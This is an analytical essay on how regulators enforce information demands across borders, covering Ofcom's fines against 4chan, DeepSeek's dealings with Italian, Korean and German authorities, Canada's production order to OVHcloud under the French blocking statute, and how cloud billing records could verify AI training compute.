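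In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not responding to its notices, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 it added £450,000 for not using age checks to keep children from pornography, £50,000 for not making a proper risk assessment, and £20,000 for gaps in the site's terms of service, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). When Ofcom renewed its demand for payment, 4chan's lawyer Preston Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

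4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington in August 2025. According to the law firm Katten, they argued that Ofcom had bypassed the mutual legal assistance treaty by emailing its orders, that the British Act violated their constitutional rights, including free speech, and that an American statute protected them from liability for users' posts. Their objection to email resembles Saint-Gobain's successful objection to the FTC's subpoena by post. The treaty argument is weaker, because Ofcom's investigation was regulatory and not criminal, although ignoring its notice can be a crime.

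Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 without deciding any of this. American law generally gives foreign governments and their agencies immunity from lawsuits. The forums relied on an exception for commercial activity, but the judge found that Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses don't do. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", according to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026).

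American courts may still protect 4chan from Ofcom's fines. 4chan says it has nothing outside the United States, so Ofcom would probably need an American court to collect them. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge as saying that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. The judge added that they need not enforce foreign penalties at all.

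Byrne is hardly neutral, but Ofcom's own figures support his view that the fines are hard to collect. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account saying that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Act. Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three were running unchanged. Nine of the companies fined up to June 2026 were abroad or gave no location, and their fines totalled £6.1 million before daily penalties, according to Ofcom's reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

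Ofcom can also ask a British court to make internet providers block a site. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains that it can do this only where a site continues to break its duties under the Act, not over an unpaid fine alone. 4chan seems to qualify, since it had not introduced the age checks Ofcom ordered. A block would keep most British users off the site, but it would not get Ofcom the risk assessment. Byrne says 4chan has already taken the possibility of a block into account.

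### What the statutes say about documents abroad

Ofcom at least had a clear right under British law to ask its questions. Under section 204 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, an information notice can require documents held outside the United Kingdom. Other British regulators have had to go to court to find out whether their powers covered documents abroad, because their statutes did not mention them.

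When the Serious Fraud Office investigated the American company KBR, it used a 1987 statute that let it demand documents from the person under investigation "or any other person". It handed its notice to a KBR executive who had come to London for a meeting, but it lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2021. The judges began from the presumption that Parliament does not intend its laws to bind foreigners abroad. KBR's American parent company had never carried on business in the United Kingdom, and the judges saw the existing system of mutual legal assistance as a further reason not to read the power broadly.

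The Competition Act also doesn't mention documents held abroad, but the competition authority won its case against BMW and Volkswagen in the Court of Appeal. Two regulators with similar wording therefore got opposite rulings, each after years of litigation. A legislature writing an AI law can spare its regulator that litigation by including a sentence like the one in section 204.

Such a sentence has little effect on a company with nothing in Britain, because only British courts have to follow it. It has more effect on companies with staff and assets there. In autumn 2026 Meta, X and TikTok went to court to challenge Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content, rather than ignoring them. They lost because they could not show that the burden was disproportionate, according to Law360 UK's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

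Ofcom's powers are in some ways broader than the AI Office's. Ofcom can demand information from anyone who appears to have it, including the cloud hosts and outside evaluators that the AI Office cannot compel to answer. It can also require a company to let it remotely watch the company's systems or a test in real time. But the 2023 Act was written for search engines, pornography sites and services where users encounter each other's content. It probably covers Character.AI, whose users publish characters for others to talk to. A chatbot that only holds private conversations may fall outside it.

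### The named senior manager

The Act also lets Ofcom put pressure on individuals. Under section 103, an information notice can require a company to name a senior manager who can make sure it complies. If the company then commits an offence by ignoring the notice, the manager does too, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. This applies even to managers abroad. A manager could well take more care to avoid a criminal record than to spare the company a fine.

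The company names the manager in its reply to the notice, so a company that never replies names nobody. The rule therefore works best on companies that were going to cooperate anyway.

The AI Office cannot demand testimony, but section 106 gives Ofcom something close to that power. In an investigation, Ofcom can require a company's current and former officers and employees to attend an interview and answer questions, and section 204 extends this to people outside the United Kingdom. Ofcom could therefore summon an engineer in California who had left the company years ago. British courts can try information offences committed abroad, but an engineer who stayed in California would face little risk of punishment unless the United States agreed to extradition, which usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

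### American measures against foreign regulators

The US government has begun to discourage companies from complying with such laws. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Apple, Meta and Microsoft. He warned that they might be breaking the American ban on unfair or deceptive business practices if they weakened Americans' privacy or censored them to satisfy foreign laws such as the Online Safety Act. His letter was about changes to products, so a company could still send Ofcom a risk assessment without going against it. That makes the letter much weaker than a blocking statute.

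In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans, and in December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the US. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the others worked for campaign groups. The US government has also refused to help with a French criminal investigation of X.

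Congress is considering bills that would go further, including the GRANITE Act, which is before both the House and the Senate. Byrne, who promotes that act, writes that either it or the HOMEFRONT Act would strip "foreign censors" of their immunity and let Americans sue them. Judge Contreras dismissed 4chan's suit on immunity grounds, so either bill could let a similar suit go ahead. Wyoming legislators have proposed a state version of GRANITE, but a state cannot take away immunity that federal law grants. Ofcom probably owns little in the United States, so an American who won damages from it might have as much trouble collecting them as Ofcom has collecting its fines.

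### Why the chatbot companies answered

The threat of a large fine does not explain the difference. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, far more than eSafety could have won from X Corp. But nobody could collect a fine from 4chan, so it had no reason to care how large the fine was.

What each company stood to lose by refusing seems more important. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi reach users through Apple's and Google's app stores, which have their own duties under the Australian codes. Apple and Google do business in Australia, so eSafety can put pressure on them. 4chan is a website and needs neither store. According to Byrne, its lawyers were working for free, so even going to court cost it little.

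The regulators also asked for different things. eSafety asked companies to describe how their safety practices compared with standards that it could not directly enforce. Ofcom asked 4chan for a document that the site was legally required to have. Ofcom later found that 4chan had not properly prepared it, so an honest answer might well have amounted to admitting a breach. Ofcom then asked for the figure it needed to set the fine.

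Character.AI had another reason to cooperate. In September 2025 the FTC had ordered it and several larger companies to explain how they protected children from their chatbots. Character.AI could hardly expect the US government to defend it against an Australian regulator asking much the same questions, and it would already have had some of the answers. 4chan could present its refusal as a defence of free speech, a cause the US government was already promoting.

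Most American companies seem to behave more like Character.AI than like 4chan. Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He has an interest in making his clients look brave, and a company that did not refuse may still have answered inadequately. Cooperation may also reduce a fine. Itai, which ran a site that used AI to undress people in photographs, gave Ofcom its information late and blocked British users, and the law firm Slaughter and May thinks this helped to reduce its fine.

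A large AI developer has customers and often offices in both countries, so it has strong reasons to answer a notice. An anonymous group that publishes model weights for free has no subscriptions to lose and no app that a store could remove. If it ignored a notice as 4chan did, Ofcom could at most have the group's website blocked, and by then other people might have copied the weights.

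## DeepSeek's answers to Italy and South Korea

A company can also answer a regulator by leaving the market. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pulled its app from Italian app stores in January 2025 and from South Korean ones in February. It argued that the Italian regulator had no power over it, and the regulator banned the service. In South Korea it admitted overlooking local law, changed its practices and restored the app about ten weeks later.

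DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou that reportedly had fewer than 200 employees at the time. According to Christakis and Raj's *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), the company said that its R1 model matched one of OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost, and its app overtook ChatGPT in the American App Store within days. Its privacy policy said that the company kept users' data on servers in China.

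### Two days in Italy

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing. It asked which personal data they collected, from where and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what they had used to train the model and how they informed people whose data they had scraped from the web. According to Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025), the companies had 20 days to reply.

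DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian stores, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone but that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

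DeepSeek's legal argument was weak but not absurd. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people inside it, even for free, but having a website that Europeans can open is not enough. DeepSeek did not advertise in Italy, and its privacy policy was only in English. However, it had put an app in the Italian app stores, and it was still serving Italian account holders while claiming never to have entered the market. The Garante held, with little discussion, that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service in Italy.

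The Garante also found that DeepSeek had broken its duty to cooperate, had given users too little information, had stored data in China without the required security, and had no representative in the EU. But the Garante had learned almost nothing about the data, and it called DeepSeek's reply wholly insufficient in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company that defies such an order risks criminal penalties and fines, but DeepSeek had no office in Italy.

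Regulators in a dozen other European countries took up the case or received complaints about it. The Irish regulator sent its own questions, and no reply has become public. The Greek regulator got a result with a much narrower demand. On 21 May it ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and on 28 May DeepSeek reported that it had chosen Prighter, a firm in Vienna. The Greek regulator closed that part of its investigation the following day, four months after Italy imposed its ban.

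Christakis and Raj wrote on 29 January 2026 that the ban was still in force. Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, an article on the Garante's annual report from July 2026, lists the order and does not report that it was lifted, so the ban is probably still in force.

### Ten weeks in South Korea

DeepSeek had no representative in South Korea either, so the country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) emailed its questions to the company. DeepSeek had launched its app there on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. It told the commission that it had failed to take Korean privacy law into account when it launched worldwide.

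The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend new downloads while officials inspected its practices, but it did not ban the service. DeepSeek suspended new downloads from 15 February, and existing users could continue using the service. DeepSeek had appointed a local representative by late February, and in March it let users keep their prompts out of AI training and submitted a privacy policy in Korean. On 10 April it stopped sending users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

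The commission published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or asking for their consent. Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* reports that an official, Nam Seok, said DeepSeek had handed over documents on these transfers. One of the four companies, Volcano, had received the text of prompts and information about users' devices. DeepSeek said it used Volcano for cloud security and to improve the app, but the commission saw no need to send whole prompts for that.

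The commission had to take some answers largely on trust. DeepSeek had written in its original privacy policy that it would collect users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms". It told officials that it had written this before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data. Officials could examine the app, but they could not search servers in China without Chinese consent.

The commission then recommended, among other things, that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano. Under Korean law, a company that accepts such recommendations within ten days is treated as if it had received a formal order, and must report on what it has done, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). This is useful against a foreign company, which could hardly contest an order it had agreed to. DeepSeek might otherwise have contested an order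 from Seoul, as it had contested the Garante's authority.

According to Asia Business Daily, Nam told reporters that DeepSeek could decide for itself when to resume downloads once it had accepted and carried out the recommendations. Downloads resumed on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. PIPC planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year. It also met the Chinese government on 28 May to call for safe management of personal data.

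### Berlin asks DeepSeek to leave

Leaving a market does not cancel a company's duties over the data it collected there. After withdrawing its app, DeepSeek still held whatever Italians had typed into its chatbot, so the Garante's questions remained valid. But a regulator can no longer threaten to exclude a company that has left. The Korean commission kept that threat because DeepSeek wanted to come back, so the commission could ask for changes and deletions during the suspension.

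On 6 May 2025 the Berlin data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or make the transfers comply with the GDPR. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner, in coordination with three other German authorities, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

Berlin used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to the service that hosts it. The service decides what to do. If it ignores a notice, it can lose its protection from liability, but only if a careful company could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That test is easier to meet for a counterfeit handbag than for a dispute about data protection. Christakis also doubts that Berlin chose the right GDPR rule, because data that a foreign company collects directly from users may not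 count as a "transfer".

According to Pulse-Z, a small online outlet, Google had said by August that it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not responded. The app was still in both companies' German app stores in January 2026.

### A warning label for the competition authority

The Italian competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer law. It suspected that DeepSeek had not properly warned users about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. It sent a notice to China on 2 April 2025 and received no response, according to DeepSeek's filing in the case, *Formulario impegni* (2025). On 16 June AGCM published the notice in its weekly bulletin instead, as its procedural rules allow.

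This time DeepSeek responded. It asked to see the case file in August, attended a hearing on 16 September represented by a Milan law firm, and answered AGCM's questions on 22 September. According to AGCM's decision (2025), DeepSeek said it had no premises outside China and trained its models on several datasets publicly available online. It also said Italians had been able to use its chatbot on the web since 2 November 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its claim to the Garante that it had never entered the Italian market.

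DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian below the chat box and on the registration page, and another after answers on medical, legal or financial matters. It said it would translate its terms of use and show them to anyone with an Italian internet address. It also promised to train its staff in Italian consumer law and to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data and penalising false answers during training.

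AGCM made the promises binding on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without finding a breach. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out. AGCM could fine DeepSeek up to €10 million for breaking them, and could reopen the case if DeepSeek's information proved incomplete or misleading. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported that the decision appeared in the bulletin on 5 January 2026. AGCM publicised it again on 30 April in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*, together with commitments from NOVA AI and the French developer Mistral.

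The commitments are hard to reconcile with the Garante's ban. To show Italian terms to people in Italy, DeepSeek has to process their IP addresses, which usually count as personal data, and the Garante had forbidden it to process any personal data of people in Italy. AGCM's decision does not mention the ban, but it discusses at length the communications regulator, AGCom, which claimed jurisdiction over the case. AGCom also reserved the right to act on the evidence AGCM had sent it, so a company's answers to one authority may reach another.

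### Why DeepSeek cooperated with some regulators

Christakis and Raj offer three reasons for the contrast between Europe and South Korea: the Korean commission had shown that it could hurt companies, Korean law gave foreign companies a more accountable local presence, and South Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country.

The Korean commission had a strong enforcement record, and so did the Garante. In 2024 the commission fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won over data it passed to foreign sellers. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports that, in a case involving the payments firm Kakao Pay, the commission used an illegal transfer to China to justify the deletion of an AI model. The Garante blocked ChatGPT in 2023 until OpenAI changed its practices, and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, a month before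 it wrote to DeepSeek. AGCM's maximum fine was lower than the Garante's, yet DeepSeek cooperated with AGCM.

The dates do not support the argument about local presence. The rule that Christakis and Raj have in mind requires a foreign company with a Korean business unit to name that unit as its representative. South Korea strengthened this requirement in April 2025, after DeepSeek had already suspended downloads and appointed a representative, and DeepSeek had no Korean unit to name. Having an EU representative did not make DeepSeek easier to reach in Italy either. AGCM still had to publish its notice nearly three weeks after DeepSeek appointed Prighter to that role.

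Market size may help explain why South Korea did better with DeepSeek than Italy in early 2025, though Christakis and Raj give no revenue or user figures for either country. It cannot explain why DeepSeek treated two Italian authorities so differently.

Time may partly explain why DeepSeek answered the two regulators differently. DeepSeek wrote to the Garante in the week its app became famous, probably with little legal advice, and the ban followed a day later. The Korean commission spent almost three months on its inspection. By September DeepSeek had Italian lawyers. Christakis and Raj concede that a small company facing a dozen regulators at once may have been overwhelmed.

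The demands also differed in cost, which probably explains DeepSeek's refusal to Berlin better than time does. AGCM wanted warnings and a translation. The Korean commission wanted DeepSeek to have a legal basis for sending data abroad and to stop sending prompts to one contractor, and DeepSeek could agree to both without moving its servers out of China. Berlin objected to storing the data in China at all. Meeting that objection might have meant building a separate European service for a chatbot that DeepSeek gives away free.

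### What the bans restrained

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators slowed DeepSeek in the West but not elsewhere. They cite Microsoft's estimates of its market share: 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. Its share remained low in North America and Europe. DeepSeek did best where American services were unavailable or too expensive, and in some regions it came preloaded on Chinese phones.

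The low European share is weak evidence that the Italian ban worked, because Europeans could use ChatGPT or its rivals instead, and many employers and governments had barred DeepSeek from work devices. Comparing Italy with Germany, where the app stayed in the stores, would give better evidence of the ban's effect, but Christakis and Raj do not make this comparison.

The US government found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1 came out. People can run the downloaded weights on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any data. The Garante's order concerned only what DeepSeek itself did with Italians' data, so it could not have limited these downloads.

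The ban did not fully stop the chatbot either. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months into the ban, AGCM's staff typed "Ciao, come stai?" into DeepSeek to see whether it behaved like a search engine, and it replied in Italian that it was well.

### What a representative adds

Under the GDPR, a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU must usually appoint a representative there in writing. Authorities then have an address in Europe to write to, as do users who want to see or delete their data. Luxembourg's regulator warned in February 2025 that without a representative this would be "difficult, if not impossible". The representative must also keep a record of what the company does with personal data, and an authority can order it to produce that record and other information. However, the representative knows only what the company tells it.

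Authorities have little scope to fine the representative. The preamble to the GDPR suggests that they can take enforcement action against it, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, interprets the law as making it liable only for its own duties. The company remains responsible for everything else. The company can also be fined for having no representative, up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI's operator €158,000 for several breaches, including the late appointment of a representative, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

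Hiring Prighter as its representative did not give DeepSeek a lead regulator. A company with its main European office in Ireland deals mostly with the Irish authority, but a representative does not count as an office, so every national authority could still pursue DeepSeek separately.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also requires foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic agent, but only if they exceed certain thresholds, such as a million daily users in Korea. The agent submits the results of the safety measures that the law requires for the most powerful models to the science ministry, and asks the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", the category with the strictest duties. If the agent breaks the law in these tasks, the breach counts as the company's own. Unlike the Korean law, the EU's AI Act requires the representative to resign if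 it believes that the developer is breaking the law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for failing to appoint an agent, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry can demand documents and inspect offices, but the companies required to appoint an agent have no office in Korea. A large developer might therefore find it cheaper to ignore the act than to ignore the GDPR, unless it feared other consequences in the Korean market.

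Appointing a domestic agent does not guarantee useful answers. On 9 September 2026 the Korean privacy commission told five companies to improve how they handled privacy requests, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). The commission found that the domestic agents of OpenAI and Nike had handled complaints poorly. DeepSeek had answered its Korean users in Chinese.

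## Canada's order to OVHcloud and the French blocking statute

The Korean privacy commission learned from DeepSeek what DeepSeek had sent to its contractor Volcano. An authority can also question the contractor. A cloud host keeps records of what each customer rented and when, and it usually has less reason than the customer to hide them. Canadian police sought such records from OVHcloud, a large French host. The dispute has led to criminal charges against OVHcloud, although nobody suspected it of the crime the police were investigating.

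### Four IP addresses

On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered OVHcloud's French parent company and its Canadian subsidiary in Montreal to give customer records to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The RCMP wanted to know who was using four IP addresses, for a national security investigation. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police sought account details and metadata but not the content of communications, according to privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critical account by a Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to such orders.

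The court had issued a production order, which under Canada's Criminal Code requires someone to hand over records they possess or control. The subsidiary replied that its parent held the records. The parent replied that it did not operate in Canada and that a French blocking statute, Law 68-678, forbade it to answer.

The French government supported the parent company. SISSE, the economy ministry's office for economic security, wrote in May 2024 and again in January 2025 that giving the data directly to the Canadian police would be illegal, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*, which draws on court documents. In February 2025 the French Justice Ministry promised "accelerated processing" if Canada requested mutual legal assistance instead. OVHcloud had already preserved the data, but the police and prosecutors insisted on the order.

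On 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. She found that the subsidiary had enough control over the records, because it could have them preserved and had earlier given the police details of a customer on a German server. She also found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, because OVHcloud had data centres there and its website presented a single global business. She held that the police could choose between a production order and the treaty route, and that national security outweighed comity towards France.

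OVHcloud asked a higher Ontario court to review the ruling and suspend the order, whose deadline was 27 October. Its lawyers argued that it would otherwise have to choose which country's law to break. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) announced that the Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstructing justice. It said it would contest the charges "fully and vigorously". No verdict had been reported by early December.

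The Criminal Code sets a maximum fine of C$250,000 for disobeying a production order without "lawful excuse". The outcome of the trial may therefore depend on whether obeying French law counts as one.

The order has been a slow way to find out who used four IP addresses. When OVHcloud announced the charges, 27 months had passed since the order and 17 since the French offer. According to the company, France would handle a treaty request within weeks. The police may have had reasons to avoid that route, because a state can refuse a treaty request and a court victory would help them in later cases.

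### What Law 68-678 forbids

The French parliament passed the blocking statute in 1968 to protect shipping companies from American inquiries. It widened the law in 1980, when American antitrust lawyers were demanding documents from French firms. Article 1 bis forbids anyone to request, seek or disclose economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings, unless a treaty or another law allows it. Article 1 forbids French nationals, residents and the staff of companies established in France to give foreign authorities information that could harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests.

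The law covers speech as well as documents, so an engineer in Paris who described a training run to an American regulator by video could break it. The regulator's lawyer could also break it by asking for that information. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine of €18,000 for a person, or €90,000 for a company.

Since April 2022 a company that receives a foreign request has had to report it to SISSE, which has a month to say whether the law applies. The company can then show SISSE's opinion to the foreign court. France had hardly ever enforced the law, and the government hoped that this procedure would make foreign judges take it more seriously. In the one well-known conviction, a lawyer was fined €10,000 for phoning a former director of a French insurer to draw out information for a lawsuit in California. France's highest criminal court upheld the fine in 2007. In 2019 a member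 of parliament, Raphaël Gauvain, proposed raising the maximum fine for companies to €10 million, but the 2022 reform did not change the penalties.

The new procedure did not help OVHcloud much. Judge Perkins-McVey accepted SISSE's view that the law applied, but gave the law little weight because France rarely enforced it and there was no "real risk" of prosecution. On that reasoning, the law can protect French companies in foreign courts only if France prosecutes some of them for breaking it. A judge might be more cautious about China's blocking rules if Beijing seemed more willing to enforce them.

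### The five American factors

American courts have dealt with Law 68-678 for decades. The leading case is *Aérospatiale*, the lawsuit over the French-built aircraft that crashed in Iowa. The makers did not dispute the court's jurisdiction. When the plaintiffs asked for documents kept in France, however, the makers objected that the request had to go through the Hague Evidence Convention and that Law 68-678 forbade them to answer directly. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that using the convention was optional and that a blocking statute does not deprive an American court of the power to order a party under its jurisdiction to produce evidence.

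Four of the nine justices thought that judges should normally try the convention first. The majority left the choice to the trial judge and pointed to five factors from a draft of the American summary of the law that Ryngaert examines in a later edition. The Ontario court did not have to apply these factors, but they are a useful check on its ruling.

| Factor | In the OVHcloud case |
|---|---|
| How important the evidence is | Hard for outsiders to judge in a national security investigation |
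| How specific the request is | Very specific: four IP addresses |
| Whether the information originated in the country that wants it | No: the servers were in France, Britain and Australia |
| Whether there is another way to get it | Yes: France had offered a faster treaty procedure |
| Whose important interests would suffer more | Canada's national security against France's control over evidence leaving its territory |

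The fourth factor is OVHcloud's best argument. OVHcloud might still have lost in an American court, because judges there have usually ordered French companies to produce documents, often after noting that France rarely prosecutes anyone under the blocking statute. However, the companies in *Aérospatiale* were defendants in a lawsuit about their own aircraft, whereas OVHcloud is in effect a witness, and the French government had promised to supply the same evidence.

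### Arguments over "virtual presence"

The idea of a virtual presence comes from *Brecknell*, a 2018 ruling in which British Columbia's Court of Appeal let the police obtain a production order against Craigslist, an American classified-ads site. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* describes an earlier Quebec case in which the police sought Snapchat records that were in California and inaccessible from Canada.

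The lawyer behind privacylawyer.ca thinks that *Brecknell* was wrong and that the Ontario judge extended it further. Craigslist had in effect accepted Canadian jurisdiction by telling the police that it would answer if they got an order. It did not take part in the hearings, and until the appeal the judges heard only from the police and prosecutors. Facebook had also complied voluntarily in a later Alberta case that the Ontario judge cited. OVHcloud's parent never agreed to comply. The Criminal Code provides only that production orders have effect throughout Canada, and the lawyer takes this as a sign that Parliament did not mean them to apply abroad.

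He also rejects the finding that the subsidiary controlled the records. The judge cited a Quebec ruling that required TD Bank to produce records held by a foreign subsidiary, but in that case a parent was answering for its subsidiary, not a subsidiary for its parent. The German example shows only that the parent once chose to help. He warns that if courts treat such help as proof of control, subsidiaries will be better off refusing.

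The finding on control looks like the weakest part of the ruling, and it conflicts with the British tribunal's view that BMW's subsidiary answered only for what it controlled. Jurisdiction over the parent is easier to defend. If a host could sell services in Canada and leave the records with a foreign parent, its customers would be beyond the reach of Canadian courts. The British judges had a similar fear that cartels would move offshore. OVHcloud's statement about the charges also helps the prosecution a little, because the company insists that each subsidiary is legally independent but then describes OVHcloud as a single provider with more than 46 data centres, "including two in Canada".

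The critics' broadest objection is that a French or Chinese court could now do the same and order a company in Toronto to break Canadian law. The ruling may also hurt Canada in its dealings with the EU. Geist (2026) writes in *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* that, according to a leaked draft statement, Canada is seeking "associated country" status under a proposed EU law on cloud services, which would let Canadian providers compete for more sensitive European government work. To qualify, a country must have no measures that let it control a provider in ways that conflict with European limits on foreign access to data. European officials might well count orders like the one to OVHcloud against Canada.

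### Microsoft's servers in Dublin

The United States settled a similar question by legislation. In December 2013 a New York judge issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to provide the emails, which were in its Dublin data centre. Unlike OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary, Microsoft could retrieve the data from its US offices, but it argued that the government was using a domestic warrant to seize data in Ireland.

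In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not extend to data abroad. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the justices ruled. It requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is, so the justices dismissed the case as moot.

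The CLOUD Act thus writes the control test into statute. Geist's *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) stresses that a provider's ownership does not settle whether the act applies. A Canadian host with American operations can be subject to it if its links to the United States are strong enough and it controls the records. Keeping data in Canada therefore does not necessarily keep it away from American prosecutors. Many European companies had advertised their clouds as protection against the CLOUD Act, so OVHcloud's dispute with Canada embarrasses them. That advertising also helps explain why OVHcloud resists so hard, since a customer who bought French legal protection would care more if OVHcloud handed over data than if it paid a fine.

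The act also allows the United States to make agreements with other countries under which each country's police can send orders directly to providers in the other. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. If a customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, a provider can ask an American court to cancel an order that would require it to break a partner country's law, but France has no such agreement.

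### Canada's bill

Canada's government introduced its own response, Bill C-22, in March 2026. The House of Commons passed it on 18 June after completing committee study, report stage and third reading in a single day, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026). The Senate passed it with amendments on 3 December by 58 votes to 6 and sent it back to the Commons, as Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can*. The part on foreign data will take effect 180 days after the bill becomes law, according to Fasken's *The Government of Canada Introduces Bill C-22* (2026).

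Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026), a judge may authorise an officer to ask a foreign telecommunications or online service for subscriber information or transmission data, meaning the records of when and how communications travelled. Commentators call this an international production order, but Geist explains in *Scoping in the Tech Giants* that the foreign company has no duty to reply. Some American companies already give police such data voluntarily, though Canadian courts may refuse to admit it as evidence if no judge approved the request beforehand. The bill removes that difficulty by letting a judge approve the request.

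Geist bases this account on the view that a Canadian production order has no force abroad. That view is hard to reconcile with the OVHcloud ruling. OVHcloud's lawyers can argue that Parliament would have had little reason to let the police make non-binding requests if they could already compel foreign companies. Prosecutors can answer that the requests give police an extra option for companies with no presence in Canada, not even a virtual one.

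The bill, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act respecting lawful access* (2026), would also let Canada's justice minister arrange for foreign decisions compelling production of the same two kinds of data to be enforced in Canada. Officials have said that the aim is to let Canada ratify a protocol to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime. Under the protocol, police in one member state can send orders for subscriber information directly to a provider in another. States may opt out of this part, and Canada's Privacy Commissioner recommended that Canada do so.

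Supporters and critics mostly disagree about whether faster access is worth the loss of safeguards. A treaty request can take months and goes through officials and a court in the other country, who can refuse it. The new request would need only a Canadian judge's approval, on "reasonable grounds to suspect" an offence. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I*, call the bill "long-overdue". Khoo, Robertson and Israel (2026), in *(Un)forced Errors*, want the government to withdraw the parts they object to. They also say it must follow its own treaty-transparency policy before proceeding with the foreign data-sharing provisions.

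### What a host knows about a training run

A regulator investigating a developer would want a host's billing records more than the names behind IP addresses. The billing records are probably the most useful information the host has, because they show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long. A regulator can use them to estimate the most computation the customer could have used.

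The EU AI Act sets its systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the threshold in about 29 days. If a host billed a developer for only one week's use of 10,000 chips, its records could therefore support the developer's claim to have stayed below the threshold. Such checks would address campaigners' complaint that the EU relies on what developers declare about themselves.

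Bills showing enough chips would prove less, since the developer might have used them for hundreds of small experiments or to answer users' questions. Technical logs would help to distinguish these uses, because training keeps thousands of chips working in step and constantly exchanging data, while demand from users varies with the time of day. But a developer can divide its work among several hosts, so that each sees only part of the total, and the largest developers also run their own data centres.

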